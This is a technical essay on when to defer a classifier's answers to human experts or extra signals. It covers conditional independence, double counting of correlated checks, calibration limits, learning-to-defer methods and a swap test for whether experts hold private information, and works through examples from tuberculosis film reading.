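Let p be the overall error rate, strictly between 0 and 1. Take any set A of films and any set B of blood results. Write a₀ and a₁ for the probability that the film is in A when the classifier is wrong and when it is right, and b₀ and b₁ for the corresponding probabilities that the blood result is in B. If Z and X are independent given C, then

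P(A and B) = p a₀b₀ + (1 − p) a₁b₁

P(A) P(B) = [p a₀ + (1 − p) a₁] [p b₀ + (1 − p) b₁]

Subtracting the second line from the first and simplifying gives

P(A and B) − P(A) P(B) = p (1 − p) (a₀ − a₁) (b₀ − b₁)

Outright independence requires this to be zero for every A and B. If X is informative about C, then a₀ ≠ a₁ for some A, so b₀ = b₁ for every B and Z is uninformative about C.

*A Note on the Relationship Between Conditional and Unconditional Independence* (2017) proves the general result behind this. Two variables that are independent given a third are also unconditionally independent exactly when their conditional distributions, which are random because they depend on the third variable, are independent of each other. When C has two values, each informative source has one distribution for right answers and a different one for wrong answers. Either source's distribution therefore determines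 C, so the two distributions cannot be independent.

When C has more than two states, X and Z can be independent both unconditionally and given C, and still both be informative about C. Suppose the classifier reports on two findings, each equally likely to be right or wrong, independently of the other, and C records which of the four combinations occurred. If the film shows whether the first finding is right and the blood test shows whether the second is, X and Z meet all of these conditions.

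The choice of assumption also affects how much a signal seems to add. If Z is independent of X given C, the last term of the information identity is zero, and

I(Z; C | X) = I(Z; C) − I(Z; X)

The signal now provides less information about correctness to someone who has the input, and the reduction exactly equals the information the signal shares with the input. The strong blood test provides 0.30 bits about correctness to someone without the film and 0.25 bits to someone who has it. A simulation that made the test fully independent of the film, but kept its overall hit and false-alarm rates, could not show this reduction.

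### Multiplying odds

Conditional independence given correctness is popular because it makes combining evidence easy. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of an error given film x and blood result z is proportional to e(x) times P(z | x, C = 0), and the probability of a right answer is proportional to 1 − e(x) times P(z | x, C = 1). Conditional independence allows x to be dropped from both probabilities of z. Dividing one expression by the other gives

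e(x, z) / (1 − e(x, z)) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] × [P(z | C = 0) / P(z | C = 1)]

The odds of an error given both the film and the blood result are the odds given the film alone, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the blood result. The factor is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8 if the strong test fires and 0.2 / 0.9 = 2/9 if it does not. For an intermediate film the odds start at 1 to 4, and an alarm raises them to 2 to 1, which is an error rate of 66.7%. The hospital needs only an estimate of e(x) and the test's two firing rates, which it could take from two separate studies. This does not work with a fully independent channel, because its firing rates given correctness have to differ between films.

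Independence given correctness is easy to confuse with independence given the diagnosis. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) assumes that, for each true label, the errors of different classifiers are independent. It suggests that this may nearly hold for advisers who did not communicate, or for algorithms with different design principles or separate sources of information. Suppose that a blood test is positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 90% of the others, regardless of what their films look like. If the classifier wrongly answers "no", the patient is infected, and the test conflicts with the answer 80% of the time. If it wrongly answers "yes", the patient is not infected, and the test conflicts with the answer 90% of the time. The conflict rate among wrong answers therefore depends on the classifier's answer, and so on the film, which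 violates independence given correctness. The hospital can fix this by using one factor for conflicts with a "no" (0.8 / 0.1 = 8) and another for conflicts with a "yes" (0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5).

Two signals can be worth far more together than separately, even though they share some information, because each one multiplies the odds. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI system each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and their flags are independent given whether the patient has the disease. One flag raises the probability of disease to 6.5%, and two raise it to 83.1%. If treatment requires a probability of at least 50%, neither source has any value alone, but together they do.

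### Double counting

Multiplying the likelihood ratios of two checks gives the wrong error rate when the checks share evidence. Suppose the model's error rate is 20% and each check fires on 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. If neither fires and they are independent given correctness, the odds of an error are 1/4 × 2/9 × 2/9 = 0.0123, an error rate of 1.2%. If the second check copies the first, it adds no information, and the error rate is 5.3% instead. When both fire, the error rate is 94.1% if they are independent given correctness, but 66.7% if the second copies the first.

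| | One check | Two checks, independent given C | Second copies the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate if all are silent | 5.3% | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| Error rate if all fire | 66.7% | 94.1% | 66.7% |

This does no harm at c = 0.15, because 1.2% and 5.3% are both below c and the gate accepts the answer either way. But it does harm at c = 0.03. A gate that treats the copy as an independent check computes an error rate of 1.2% and accepts the 76% of cases in which both checks are silent, including errors that make up 4% of all cases. It defers the other 24%, so its loss is 0.04 + 0.24 × 0.03 = 0.047. Deferring everything would have a loss of 0.03, so the hospital would be better off without either check. If the checks were independent given correctness, the same gate would have a loss of 0.018.

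Partial copying has an intermediate effect. If the second check copied the first in half of all cases and was independent in the rest, the error rate after two silent checks would be 3.4%. The hospital can measure this error rate from cases whose outcomes it later learns. Among 200 cases on which both checks were silent, it should find two or three errors if the checks are independent given correctness, and ten or eleven if the second always copies the first.

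### Dependence between tests and a judge

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-Anchored Hallucination Calibration Reranking for Verilog Code Generation*, measured how far two sources of evidence depart from independence. Nine language models each wrote ten candidate circuits for every problem in Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits, and the task was to pick a correct one. One source was a set of tests that a model wrote from the requirement alone. The other was a judge model that read the requirement and a candidate's code but not the test results.

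The researchers add up a score from each source and justify the sum with the same Bayesian argument that lets odds be multiplied. That argument assumes conditional independence, which they call a modelling choice because both sources start from the same requirement. If that requirement is vague, the tests may check for a misreading that the judge also accepts.

They looked at 533 instances from one benchmark, each with at least one correct and one wrong candidate, and recorded how often each source ranked a wrong candidate first. The last column is the product of the two separate failure rates.

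| Circuits | Tests choose wrongly | Judge chooses wrongly | Both do | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 38.1% | 24.8% | 16.1% | 9.4% |
| Combinational (no memory) | 24.4% | 18.5% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Sequential (with memory) | 50.5% | 30.5% | 22.2% | 15.4% |
| Finite-state machines | 48.4% | 37.4% | 25.8% | 18.1% |

The tests and the judge failed together 1.71 times as often as independence predicts, and 1.73 times as often on a second benchmark. The tests chose wrongly on 65% of the instances the judge got wrong, but on 29% of the others.

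Yang and colleagues conclude that the dependence between the two sources' failures varies with the style of circuit and is strongest for state machines, whose specifications often omit details such as reset behaviour. Their figures support this only in part. Joint failures are most frequent for state machines, but mainly because each source fails more often there. The ratio of observed joint failures to the number expected under independence is highest for combinational circuits, at about 2.1, compared with 1.4 for the other two kinds. The correlation between the two sources' failures is close to 0.3 for all three kinds.

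The researchers point out that some of that correlation comes from problems that are hard for both sources, so it overstates how often the two share a particular misreading. A gate that could detect hard problems from the input would account for this part of the dependence. The figures are also only indirect evidence against the conditional independence behind the sum, because they concern which of ten candidates a source ranks first, while the independence assumption is about a single candidate.

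Even so, the two sources worked better together than either did alone, so dependence does not rule out a gain. On the first benchmark, the tests alone led to a correct choice in 58.0% of cases, the judge alone in 62.8% and the combination in 65.1%. On the second, the figures were 62.5%, 63.1% and 68.3%.

Showing the judge the test results before it decided lowered accuracy to 60.6% on the first benchmark and 63.7% on the second. On the first, this was worse than the judge did without the test results. The judge tended to approve candidates that passed and reject those that failed, even though about half of the correct candidates failed the tests. Collecting the evidence separately avoids this anchoring, but it doesn't make the sources statistically independent. The test-writer and the judge ran on the same fine-tuned model, and language models can share errors even when neither sees the other's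 output.

### When people neglect the correlation

People can also double count evidence. Amin and colleagues model a person who treats an AI system's advice as independent of her own evidence given the truth, although some of the advice comes from the same sources as her evidence. They cite experiments by Enke and Zimmermann as evidence that people make this mistake, which is called correlation neglect.

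In the model, the person estimates an unknown quantity and her loss is the squared error. There is a large pool of equally informative clues, of which she sees some and the AI system sees some. The overlap λ is the share of the AI system's clues that she already has. Let τ₀ be the precision (one over the variance) of what everyone knows beforehand, τ_H the precision of her own evidence and τ_A that of the AI system's. Alone, her expected loss is 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H). With the advice it is

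1/T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the loss she would have if the two bodies of evidence were independent given the truth, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. Comparing the two losses shows that advice helps her only if τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1). Any advice therefore helps if less than half of the AI system's evidence overlaps with hers, but if more than half does, advice weaker than this threshold increases her loss.

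For example, let τ₀ = τ_H = 1, so that her loss alone is 0.5. Suppose an AI system with a precision of 0.5 shares two thirds of its clues with her. Its advice would lower her loss to 0.483 if she allowed for the overlap correctly, but with correlation neglect it raises her loss to 0.507. She is then better off not seeing the advice, even though it has positive value in the sense of V. At the same overlap, she gains from advice once the system's precision exceeds 0.67, but beyond 1.11 the system does better alone than she does with its help. When the overlap is above 75%, she and the system together never do better than the better of the two alone.

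Improving the AI system may not change how much its clues overlap with the person's. If a better system draws more clues at random from the same pool, the share that the person already knows stays about the same. That share changes if the system gains access to a new kind of evidence, such as a new sensor. So a system's benchmark score, which it earns working alone, is a poor guide to how much it will add to what a particular person knows.

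The cutoff of one half is specific to this model, which assumes normal distributions and squared error. Under squared error, every mistake in a probability or estimate increases the loss. But for a gate, overconfidence from double counting matters only if it puts the believed error rate on the wrong side of c.

### No free lunch from calibrated confidence

Calibration does not safeguard against these problems. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove that a rule that follows whichever of a classifier and a doctor is surer is not safe, even when both give calibrated probabilities.

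Their theorem is about two or more agents who give calibrated probabilities for a yes-or-no outcome. A fixed, deterministic rule maps these probabilities alone to an answer, and accuracy counts both kinds of error equally. The theorem states that if a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate agent, under any joint distribution of outcomes and calibrated predictions, then it must always follow the same agent, apart from ties at exactly one half and cases in which some agent is certain.

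The proof shows how to construct counterexamples. Applying its method to the rule "follow the more confident agent", with predictions of 0.9 and 0.4, produces these 64 patients. The two right-hand columns show each agent's probability that the patient does not have tuberculosis.

| Patients | Tuberculosis? | Classifier | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 27 | No | 0.9 | 1 |
| 2 | No | 1 | 0.4 |
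| 3 | Yes | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 27 | No | 1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | No | 0.4 | 1 |

Both agents are calibrated. The classifier gives thirty patients a 0.9 probability of being healthy, and 27 of them are. It gives another five a probability of 0.4, and two of them are healthy. The doctor's probabilities have the same pattern, but the five patients given 0.4 are different ones. Working alone, each agent makes five errors, missing three patients with tuberculosis and wrongly suspecting two healthy ones. The rule follows the more confident agent, which always favours "healthy", so it misses all six sick patients and makes six errors, more than either agent alone.

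An ordinary gate does no better here. If it accepts the classifier's answer at 0.9 or 1 and defers to the doctor at 0.4, it gives the same answers as the other rule, so it makes the same six errors, and the hospital also has to pay for the doctor's time.

Calibration describes each agent's predictions separately, so a prediction of 0.9 can be right nine times in ten overall and still be wrong every time the other agent predicts 0.4. The exception is a prediction of exactly 0 or 1, which a calibrated agent always gets right, whatever the other agent predicts. A rule can therefore rely mainly on one agent and let the other override it to catch obvious errors, but only when the other is certain, and a probability of 0.95 is not enough. This exception does not cover rules that act on any highly confident signal, as prior-gated controllers do.

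These findings are consistent with the result that V cannot be negative, because V compares the best gates for a known joint distribution of X, Z and C, whereas the theorem concerns a rule fixed in advance and applied to every possible distribution. Peng and colleagues identify two features that allow other methods to succeed, one of which is independence. For example, if three doctors are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent given the diagnosis, a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time, compared with 70% if they always make the same errors.

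The other is labelled joint data, meaning records that contain both agents' predictions and the true outcome for the same cases. With such records, the hospital would see that every patient with a 0.9 and a 0.4 had tuberculosis. A rule that calls those six patients positive makes no errors on the 64. Separate validation studies of the classifier and the doctor, however large, would not reveal the pattern. Methods that learn when to defer use such joint data, and the theorem suggests that without independence nothing can replace it.

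The theorem covers only accuracy. For squared error, a simple average of the agents' probabilities is never worse than the worst agent. The theorem also does not obviously extend to problems with more than two possible answers.

### Signals that change direction

Joint data from one setting may not carry over to another. In *Same Signal, Opposite Meaning*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that solve tasks in several steps. At each step, a gate can trigger extra computation to try out alternative actions before the agent commits to one. Many gates do this when the model is uncertain. Uncertainty is often measured by token entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next words.

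The researchers measured the rank correlation between entropy and the benefit of the extra computation for six environments and three models. This benefit corresponds to the difference between the two error probabilities in the deferral rule for a fallible doctor, and is not the same as the chance of an error.

| Environment | Qwen3 | Phi-3.5 | Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | −0.33 | +0.18 | −0.35 |
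| FEVER (fact checking) | −0.12 | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| APPS (programming) | +0.32 | −0.02 | −0.25 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | +0.13 | +0.34 | +0.29 |

WebShop was the only environment where high entropy indicated a benefit for all three models. In three other environments, the direction of the correlation depended on the model. The remaining two had no significant positive correlation for any model.

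Li and colleagues tested how much the direction matters by training a gate on several features and then reversing the sign of all its weights. With Qwen3, success fell from 49.8% to 13.0% on FEVER, from 95.2% to 58.2% on HotpotQA, and from 43.8% to 20.6% on WebShop. In the other three environments it fell by less than three points. On FEVER, the reversed gate did much worse than an agent that never used extra computation, which succeeded 37.0% of the time.

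Their explanation is that uncertainty has two sources. An agent may be uncertain because it has several workable options, and then trying them out helps. It may also lack the evidence it needs, and then extra computation starts from the same bad information and can make things worse. The overall correlation depends on the mix of these two cases, which varies with the task and what the model already knows. The two coins are an extreme example. Tails on Z indicates an error when X is heads and a right answer when X is tails, so Z is uncorrelated with errors when averaged over X.

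The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The researchers changed how much information the agent could find in HotpotQA. Putting the correct evidence into the prompt raised the correlation from −0.04 to +0.31, as they expected. Restricting the evidence should have made the correlation more negative, but it rose to +0.12. The starting value of −0.04 is also far from the −0.33 they report elsewhere for the same environment and model. The changes of direction were measured and don't depend on whether this explanation is right.

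Their remedy is to learn the direction from outcomes in each combination of environment and model. At randomly chosen steps, they run the agent from the same state with and without the extra computation and record which does better. Choosing steps at random matters because a gate trained only on uncertain steps would learn little about the steps where the model was confident. This gate had the highest success rate of the gates they compared in 16 of 18 combinations. With Llama-3.1 on FEVER, it reached 54.7%, against 56.3% for a gate with a fixed direction. The useful computation on FEVER is concentrated in the first few steps, which random sampling can easily miss.

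## Deferring to an expert whose information the gate cannot see

Much of what doctors know is never available to the gate. A doctor may remember the patient, ask about his symptoms or find an older film in her archive, but only after she receives the film.

### What the gate loses

A gate that sees z defers when e(x, z) > q(x, z) + k, the rule for a fallible doctor with error probability q and fee k. If only the doctor sees z, the gate has to work with averages over all patients who have the same film:

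e(x) > q(x) + k, where q(x) = E[q(x, Z) | X = x]

Suppose the classifier is right on 70% of a certain kind of film. Let Z be 1 if the doctor has an earlier film of the same patient, as she does for 60% of patients. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose she is right exactly when Z = 1, the classifier's errors are unrelated to Z, and k is 0.05.

A gate with access to Z defers to the doctor on the 60% of patients with an earlier film, where the doctor never errs, and accepts the classifier's answer on the rest. Its loss is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.15. Without Z, the gate can use only the doctor's overall accuracy of 60%. Deferring on every patient would give a loss of 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.45, so the gate accepts all the classifier's answers, for a loss of 0.30.

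If 80% of patients had an earlier film, the gate without Z would defer every case, for a loss of 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.25. This is lower than the classifier's 0.30, so the doctor's private information helps even without the gate having access to it. A gate with access to Z would reduce the loss further, to 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10.

In both versions, not seeing Z adds 0.15 to the loss.

### Learning to defer

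The methods below all build on the formulation by Mozannar and Sontag, who train a classifier and a gate together. Each training record holds an input x, its true label y and the expert's answer m for the same case. The expert may use information beyond x, but the records don't contain it. Mozannar and Sontag remark that the hard part is then to learn when to defer without this information.

If the only aim is to minimize errors, their optimal rule defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right, given x, as the most likely label. An expert who saw only x could never be more likely to be right than that label, because naming it is the best anyone can do from x. With unlimited data and a perfect classifier, deferral could therefore reduce errors only if the expert had information beyond x. Real classifiers fall short of that ideal, so an expert who sees only the film can still be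 worth asking.

To learn the rule, Mozannar and Sontag treat "defer" as one more label. The network has an output for each real label and one for deferral, and the outputs sum to one. The training loss on every record is minus the logarithm of the output for the true label. If the expert was right on that record, the loss also includes minus the logarithm of the deferral output. Let a(x) be the probability that the expert is right given x. They prove that the loss is lowest when the outputs are

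P(Y = y | x) / (1 + a(x)) for each label y, and a(x) / (1 + a(x)) for deferral

Picking the largest output then gives the optimal rule. In the example with 60% earlier films, suppose the two labels have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. The outputs are 0.44 and 0.19 for the labels and 0.38 for deferral, so the network keeps the case. With 80% earlier films, the outputs are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.44, so the network defers. The outputs depend on Z only through the average a(x).

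The guarantee covers networks that can represent any function. A more limited classifier may fit some cases only at the expense of others, which is the reason for training it together with the gate. Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier limited to a straight boundary. The expert is perfect on the larger group, partly because she has side information about cases that x cannot separate. A classifier trained alone on both groups will probably fit neither. With joint training, the gate can leave the larger group to the expert while the classifier fits the smaller one well. The gate can do this without the side information because x shows which group a case belongs to, and therefore where the expert is strong.

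### When neither answer is enough

Deferral uses either the model's answer or the expert's. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) construct a case in which the model and the expert each have half of the information needed. Each combination of two binary features corresponds to one of four equally likely labels. The model receives only the first feature, which might summarise a patient's vital signs, and the expert sees only the second, which might come from talking to the patient. Each can rule out two labels but must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. Pugnana and colleagues conclude that no gate based on the first feature can exceed 50% accuracy, whereas a model that received both features would always be right.

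The 50% limit holds only if the expert guesses at random. If she instead always answers as if the first feature were 0, her accuracy is still 50%, but she is right exactly when that feature is 0, which the gate can see. The gate can defer those cases and keep the others, on which the model is right half the time, for an overall accuracy of 75%. A gate can therefore use a fixed habit in the expert's guesses, and her past answers would reveal that habit. Combining the two features is still better than any choice between the answers.

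Their alternative, learning to ask, has a standard model f that uses x and an enriched model g that uses x together with the expert's feedback h. The feedback can be her answer, her degree of certainty or the result of an extra test. The gate still sees only x when it decides whether to ask. Define

Δ(x) = (expected loss of f given x) − (expected loss of g given x)

where the loss of g is an average over the feedback the expert might give. If the hospital can ask on at most a share β of cases, the best gate asks when Δ(x) exceeds a threshold τ. For β = 0.2, τ is the value that 20% of cases exceed, or zero if asking would help on fewer than 20%. The threshold plays the same role as a fee per question.

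This changes the answers as well as the routing, since g can give an answer that neither the model nor the expert would have given alone. A comparison with deferral therefore measures both what the feedback adds to the answers and how well the gate chooses.

In their synthetic test, a decision tree that used two of the four features stood in for the expert, and a small neural network used the other two. When the gate could ask the expert about more than half of the cases, both versions of learning to ask were substantially more accurate than deferral. The version that trained f, g and the gate jointly was ahead at every rate of asking. The other version trained g first and then treated it as the expert in ordinary learning to defer. It did worse than deferral when f had to handle 70% or more of the cases, because it relied too heavily on g.

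Another experiment used about 4,400 chest X-rays, each read by at least three physicians for four conditions. The task was to tell healthy patients from the rest. When the feedback was a single yes-or-no answer, simulated by a random draw based on the physicians' votes, learning to ask did no better than deferral. When the feedback was the share of physicians who reported each condition, learning to ask improved accuracy by up to about 5% over deferral, with the gate asking on 90% of the X-rays.

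Part of that gain may come from the number of physicians, because the vote shares pool at least three readings while the deferral system received one simulated answer. The physicians also read the same image as the model, so this experiment tests richer feedback about a shared input and does not show what happens when the expert has information the model lacks.

### Choosing an expert and her advice

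A hospital can also pay to give the doctor more information. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) studies a gate that chooses both an expert and a source of advice for her, based only on x. The hospital then pays for both, and only the chosen expert receives the advice before she answers.

The optimal rule first picks the best source of advice for each expert, taking fees into account and allowing "no advice" as an option. It then compares the experts, each paired with its best option.

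Suppose two doctors each charge 0.05 and a blood test costs 0.03. Dr A misreads 25% of films without the test and 15% with it. Dr B misreads 20% without it and 19% with it.

| | Without the test | With the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Dr B | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The best choice is Dr A with the test, although Dr B is better without it. A gate that chose the doctor first, by accuracy without the test, would pick Dr B and end up with a loss of 0.25.

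Learning this rule requires the error rate of every expert with every source of advice, and buying advice from all the sources for each training record is expensive. Montreuil and colleagues reduce the expense with a reference expert who works without advice, so each labelled record shows whether the reference was right. They estimate how often an expert–source pair errs when the reference is right and when it is wrong, then average the two rates, weighted by how often each case occurs. If the pair errs on 10% of the cases the reference gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong, and the reference gets 20% wrong, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 20%. Records for which no advice was bought still improve the estimate of how often the reference is wrong.

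The researchers tested the method on fact checking, with three language models as experts and four sets of retrieved passages as advice, and on fraud detection, with three classifiers and four sets of extra customer data. With every source available in training, the method had the lowest average loss, fees included, at every advice fee they tried, beating alternatives that included ordinary deferral, which cannot buy advice. It did only slightly better than a standard way of training the same choice of expert and source, with a loss of 0.576 against 0.584 at one fee in fact checking and 0.253 against 0.258 at one fee in fraud detection. The researchers measured these losses on development data that they also used to choose settings, so the figures may be slightly too low.

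Spreading the same number of purchased sources over more training records usually gave a lower loss than buying every source for fewer records. This was true at all nine budgets in fact checking and at eight of nine in fraud detection.

### Correcting an answer after buying it

An expert can be inaccurate in a predictable way. Suppose a hospital forecasts tomorrow's admissions, and an outside forecaster's number is always two patients too high. Her unchanged forecast has a squared error of 4. If the hospital's own forecast has an expected squared error of 3, the hospital has no reason to pay for hers as it stands. But subtracting two from her forecast removes the error, which makes it worth any fee below 3, measured in the same units as squared error.

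Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study such corrections for numerical predictions made one after another. In each round the system has its own prediction h and knows each expert's fee, but no expert's answer. It either uses h or picks an expert and fixes a correction function Δ. If it picks an expert, it pays the fee, sees her answer M and predicts

M + Δ(M − h)

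The function must be fixed before the system buys an answer, but its value depends on that answer, so it can reduce large disagreements with h more strongly than small ones. The system sees the true outcome after every round, whether or not it bought an answer.

For each expert, the system estimates the squared error of its own prediction, then subtracts her fee and the estimated squared error of her corrected answer. It adds a bonus that is larger for experts it has learned little about, and buys from the expert with the highest total if that total is positive. The first corrections are poor, so without the bonus the system might stop buying from an expert before it had learned how to correct her answers, and it would then get no more data on her.

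Montreuil and colleagues compared this method with seven others that buy experts' answers and use them unchanged. The experts were prediction models or simulated sensors. The costs below are average squared error plus fees.

| Data | With corrections | Best of the seven others | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.0809 | 0.0832 | 2.7% |
| Melbourne temperatures | 4.49 | 4.61 | 2.7% |
| Jena weather | 3.73 | 4.02 | 7.3% |
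| Delhi climate | 2.59 | 2.64 | 1.7% |

On the Jena and Delhi data, the new router requested an answer in every test round, so none of its advantage there came from skipping requests. When the researchers gave two other routers the same corrections, one matched the new router on three of the four datasets. Most of the gain seems to come from the corrections, and little from the new way of choosing when to request an answer.

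### How finely a router must see

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, argue that hidden information is a more basic problem for delegation, where a router sends each case to either the person or the model, than for combination, where a rule merges both answers. They describe a router by how it groups cases. The router has the person's average accuracy for each group but cannot tell the cases within a group apart. They prove that such a router has the lowest possible risk if and only if its groups separate the cases on which the person is more likely to be right from those on which the model is.

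For example, suppose a doctor is right on 90% of children's films and 60% of adults' films, the two are equally common, and the classifier is right on 80% of both. A router that puts all films in one group never defers, because the doctor's average accuracy is only 75%, so overall accuracy stays at 80%. A router that separates children from adults can defer on the children's films alone, which raises overall accuracy to 85%.

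The more specialised the doctor's knowledge, the finer these groups may have to be. Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that a router fine enough to follow an expert closely might capture so much of her knowledge that she would no longer be needed. If she relies on information z that is not in x, no grouping of x is fine enough in general. The best router based on x performs as well as the best router that also uses z only if, for each x, her probability of being right stays on the same side of the model's confidence for every value of z.

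The argument about absorbing her knowledge is the weaker part. A router needs enough information to predict where the doctor is likely to be right, which can be far less than it would need to predict her answers. In the example with earlier films, the hospital could add a field to its records indicating whether an earlier film exists. The gate would then have all of Z but no information about what the film shows.

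The condition on z is also incomplete because it uses the model's probability of being right given x alone. A signal such as the blood test is also informative about the model's errors, so the rule should compare the model's and the expert's error probabilities given both x and z.

The theorem concerns the lowest possible risk, so an imperfect router can still be useful. A router with coarse groups can do better than either party alone.

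One common method for combining a classifier's prediction with a person's multiplies the classifier's probability for each label by how often people give the observed answer when that label is true. This assumes that the person and the classifier are independent given the label, so it double counts evidence when they look at the same picture. When Nalisnick and colleagues tested the method on nearly 29,000 image classifications by 145 people, the best-calibrated version of the classifier never produced the best combined predictions. It did in a second test, on photographs of skin lesions, where they simulated a person who knew only the patient's age and sex and the lesion's position on the body. They assume that separate features are independent given the label, but this can fail. For example, a severe infection could affect both a film and a blood test.

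### The price of asking every time

Combining answers on every case also incurs the expert's fee on every case. The first example, with earlier films for 60% of the patients and a fee of 0.05, shows the benefit this can bring.

| Arrangement | Fees | Errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate sees Z, then routes | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Gate routes without Z | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Doctor reads every film and gives only a yes or no | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
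| Doctor reads every film and also reports Z | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |

In the third row, the classifier and the doctor are each assumed to do equally well on "yes" and "no" cases. When they disagree, the classifier is right 61% of the time, so the best way to combine their answers is always to use the classifier's, and the doctor's fee is wasted. If she also reports whether she had an earlier film, the hospital can use her answer when she had one and the classifier's when she didn't. This is nearly as good as a gate that receives Z in advance, and the difference of 0.02 is the fee for the 40% of films on which she could not help.

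Under delegation, sending the radiologist the wrong film can turn a right answer into a wrong one. With a well-trained combination that has access to Z, the hospital can keep the classifier's answer, so an unnecessary question costs only the fee. In this example, asking every time beats never asking as long as the fee is below 0.30 − 0.12 = 0.18. If a clinic's radiologist can read only fifty films a day, her time is the limit, and the clinic also needs a gate to decide when to ask her. That gate uses only x, so the clinic will still ask about some patients when she has nothing to add.

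The experiments suggest that much of the benefit depends on asking often. On the chest X-rays, Pugnana and colleagues found that learning to ask beat both the simulated expert and the model only when it requested the physicians' vote shares on at least 95% of the films. The correction method in *A Query Is Not a Commitment* shows a similar pattern on the Jena data, where the researchers raised the fee for an answer in steps and retuned every method each time. At the lowest fee, the method asked in 96% of rounds and its cost was 7.7% below that of the best alternative. That advantage fell to 1.7% at 12.5 times the lowest fee and to 0.2% at fifty times, where the method asked in one round in a thousand.

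## Testing whether human experts add information

Suppose a doctor and the classifier have both read every film for several years, and the hospital later learned which patients had tuberculosis. The hospital can check these records for evidence that the doctor has information the film lacks before paying for her readings as a side signal.

### Why average accuracy is the wrong comparison

An expert can be less accurate than an algorithm and still have information that the algorithm's input lacks, so comparing their accuracy can miss what the expert adds. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a numerical example. The outcome is Y = X + U + noise, where X is uniform between −2 and 2, U is uniform between −1 and 1, and the noise is standard normal. The algorithm has only X and predicts that Y will equal X, which is the best possible prediction from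 X. The expert has both X and U but uses them crudely. She predicts sign(X) + sign(U), where each sign is +1 or −1, plus some random error.

The algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. The best linear rescaling of her predictions reduces her error to 1.92, still much worse than the algorithm's. But her prediction contains sign(U), which cannot be computed from X. Predicting X plus a quarter of the difference between her prediction and sign(X) gives an expected squared error of 1.21, lower than either alone.

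The comparison can also mislead in the other direction. A doctor may beat the classifier only because she is better at reading films. A better classifier could then match her, and V would be zero.

### The swap test

Let Ŷ be the expert's prediction of the outcome Y. Alur and colleagues test the null hypothesis that Y and Ŷ are independent given X. For a yes-or-no diagnosis where X is the film, X determines the classifier's answer, so given X, knowing Y is the same as knowing C, whether that answer is correct. The null hypothesis is then that Z, the doctor's reading, is independent of C given X. If it is false, no algorithm that uses only X can capture all the information in her readings about the outcome.

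The test relies on pairs of patients with the same input. If the doctor has no other information about them, she cannot tell which of the two is more likely to be ill. She may still give different answers, but then it is a matter of chance which patient gets which. The procedure has five steps:

1. Form L pairs of cases, each time taking the two remaining cases whose inputs are closest.
2. Compute the expert's loss on the paired cases, for example her number of errors.
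3. Toss a fair coin for each pair and swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads, leaving the inputs and outcomes where they are. Compute the loss again.
4. Repeat the third step K times, for example 1,000 times.
5. Find the share of swapped datasets with a lower loss than the real one, counting each tie with probability one half. This share is, in effect, the p-value.

A small p-value means that the expert matched her predictions to the right patients more often than chance would explain.

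With yes-or-no predictions, most pairs don't affect the result, because a swap changes the number of errors only if exactly one of the two patients was ill and the expert gave them different answers. In such a pair she is either right about both patients or wrong about both. Under the null hypothesis these are equally likely, so the test is much like checking whether a coin is fair. Each such swap adds or removes one missed case and one false alarm together, so the result is the same however the hospital weighs the two kinds of error.

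### When the matches are imperfect

If the inputs in a pair differ slightly, the expert may answer differently because of that difference, even though she has no private information. For a pair with inputs x and x′ and predictions ŷ and ŷ′, define the odds ratio

r = [P(ŷ | x) P(ŷ′ | x′)] / [P(ŷ′ | x) P(ŷ | x′)]

It compares the probability of the observed arrangement with that of the swapped one, and equals 1 if the inputs are identical. Let ε be the largest value of |1/(1 + r) − 1/2| over all pairs. Alur and colleagues prove that, at a significance level of α, the test rejects a true null hypothesis with a probability of at most

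α + [1 − (1 − ε)^L] + 1/(K + 1)

The middle term grows quickly with the number of pairs. If r is 1.04 in the worst pair, ε is about 0.01, and with 100 pairs the term is 0.63. This is a worst-case bound, but false rejections also occurred in a simulation by Alur and colleagues. They generated 500 cases with three continuous features and an expert who used only those features. When they paired all 500 cases, the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis in every run. Within a pair, the case with the larger features tended to have both the larger outcome and the larger prediction, so swapping the predictions usually increased the loss.

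Using only the closest pairs reduces this problem but makes private information harder to detect. In another simulation, every pair could affect the result and the expert was right on 60% of them. With 150 pairs, the test detected her information about 80% of the time. With 25 pairs, it reached that rate only if she was right on roughly 75% of them.

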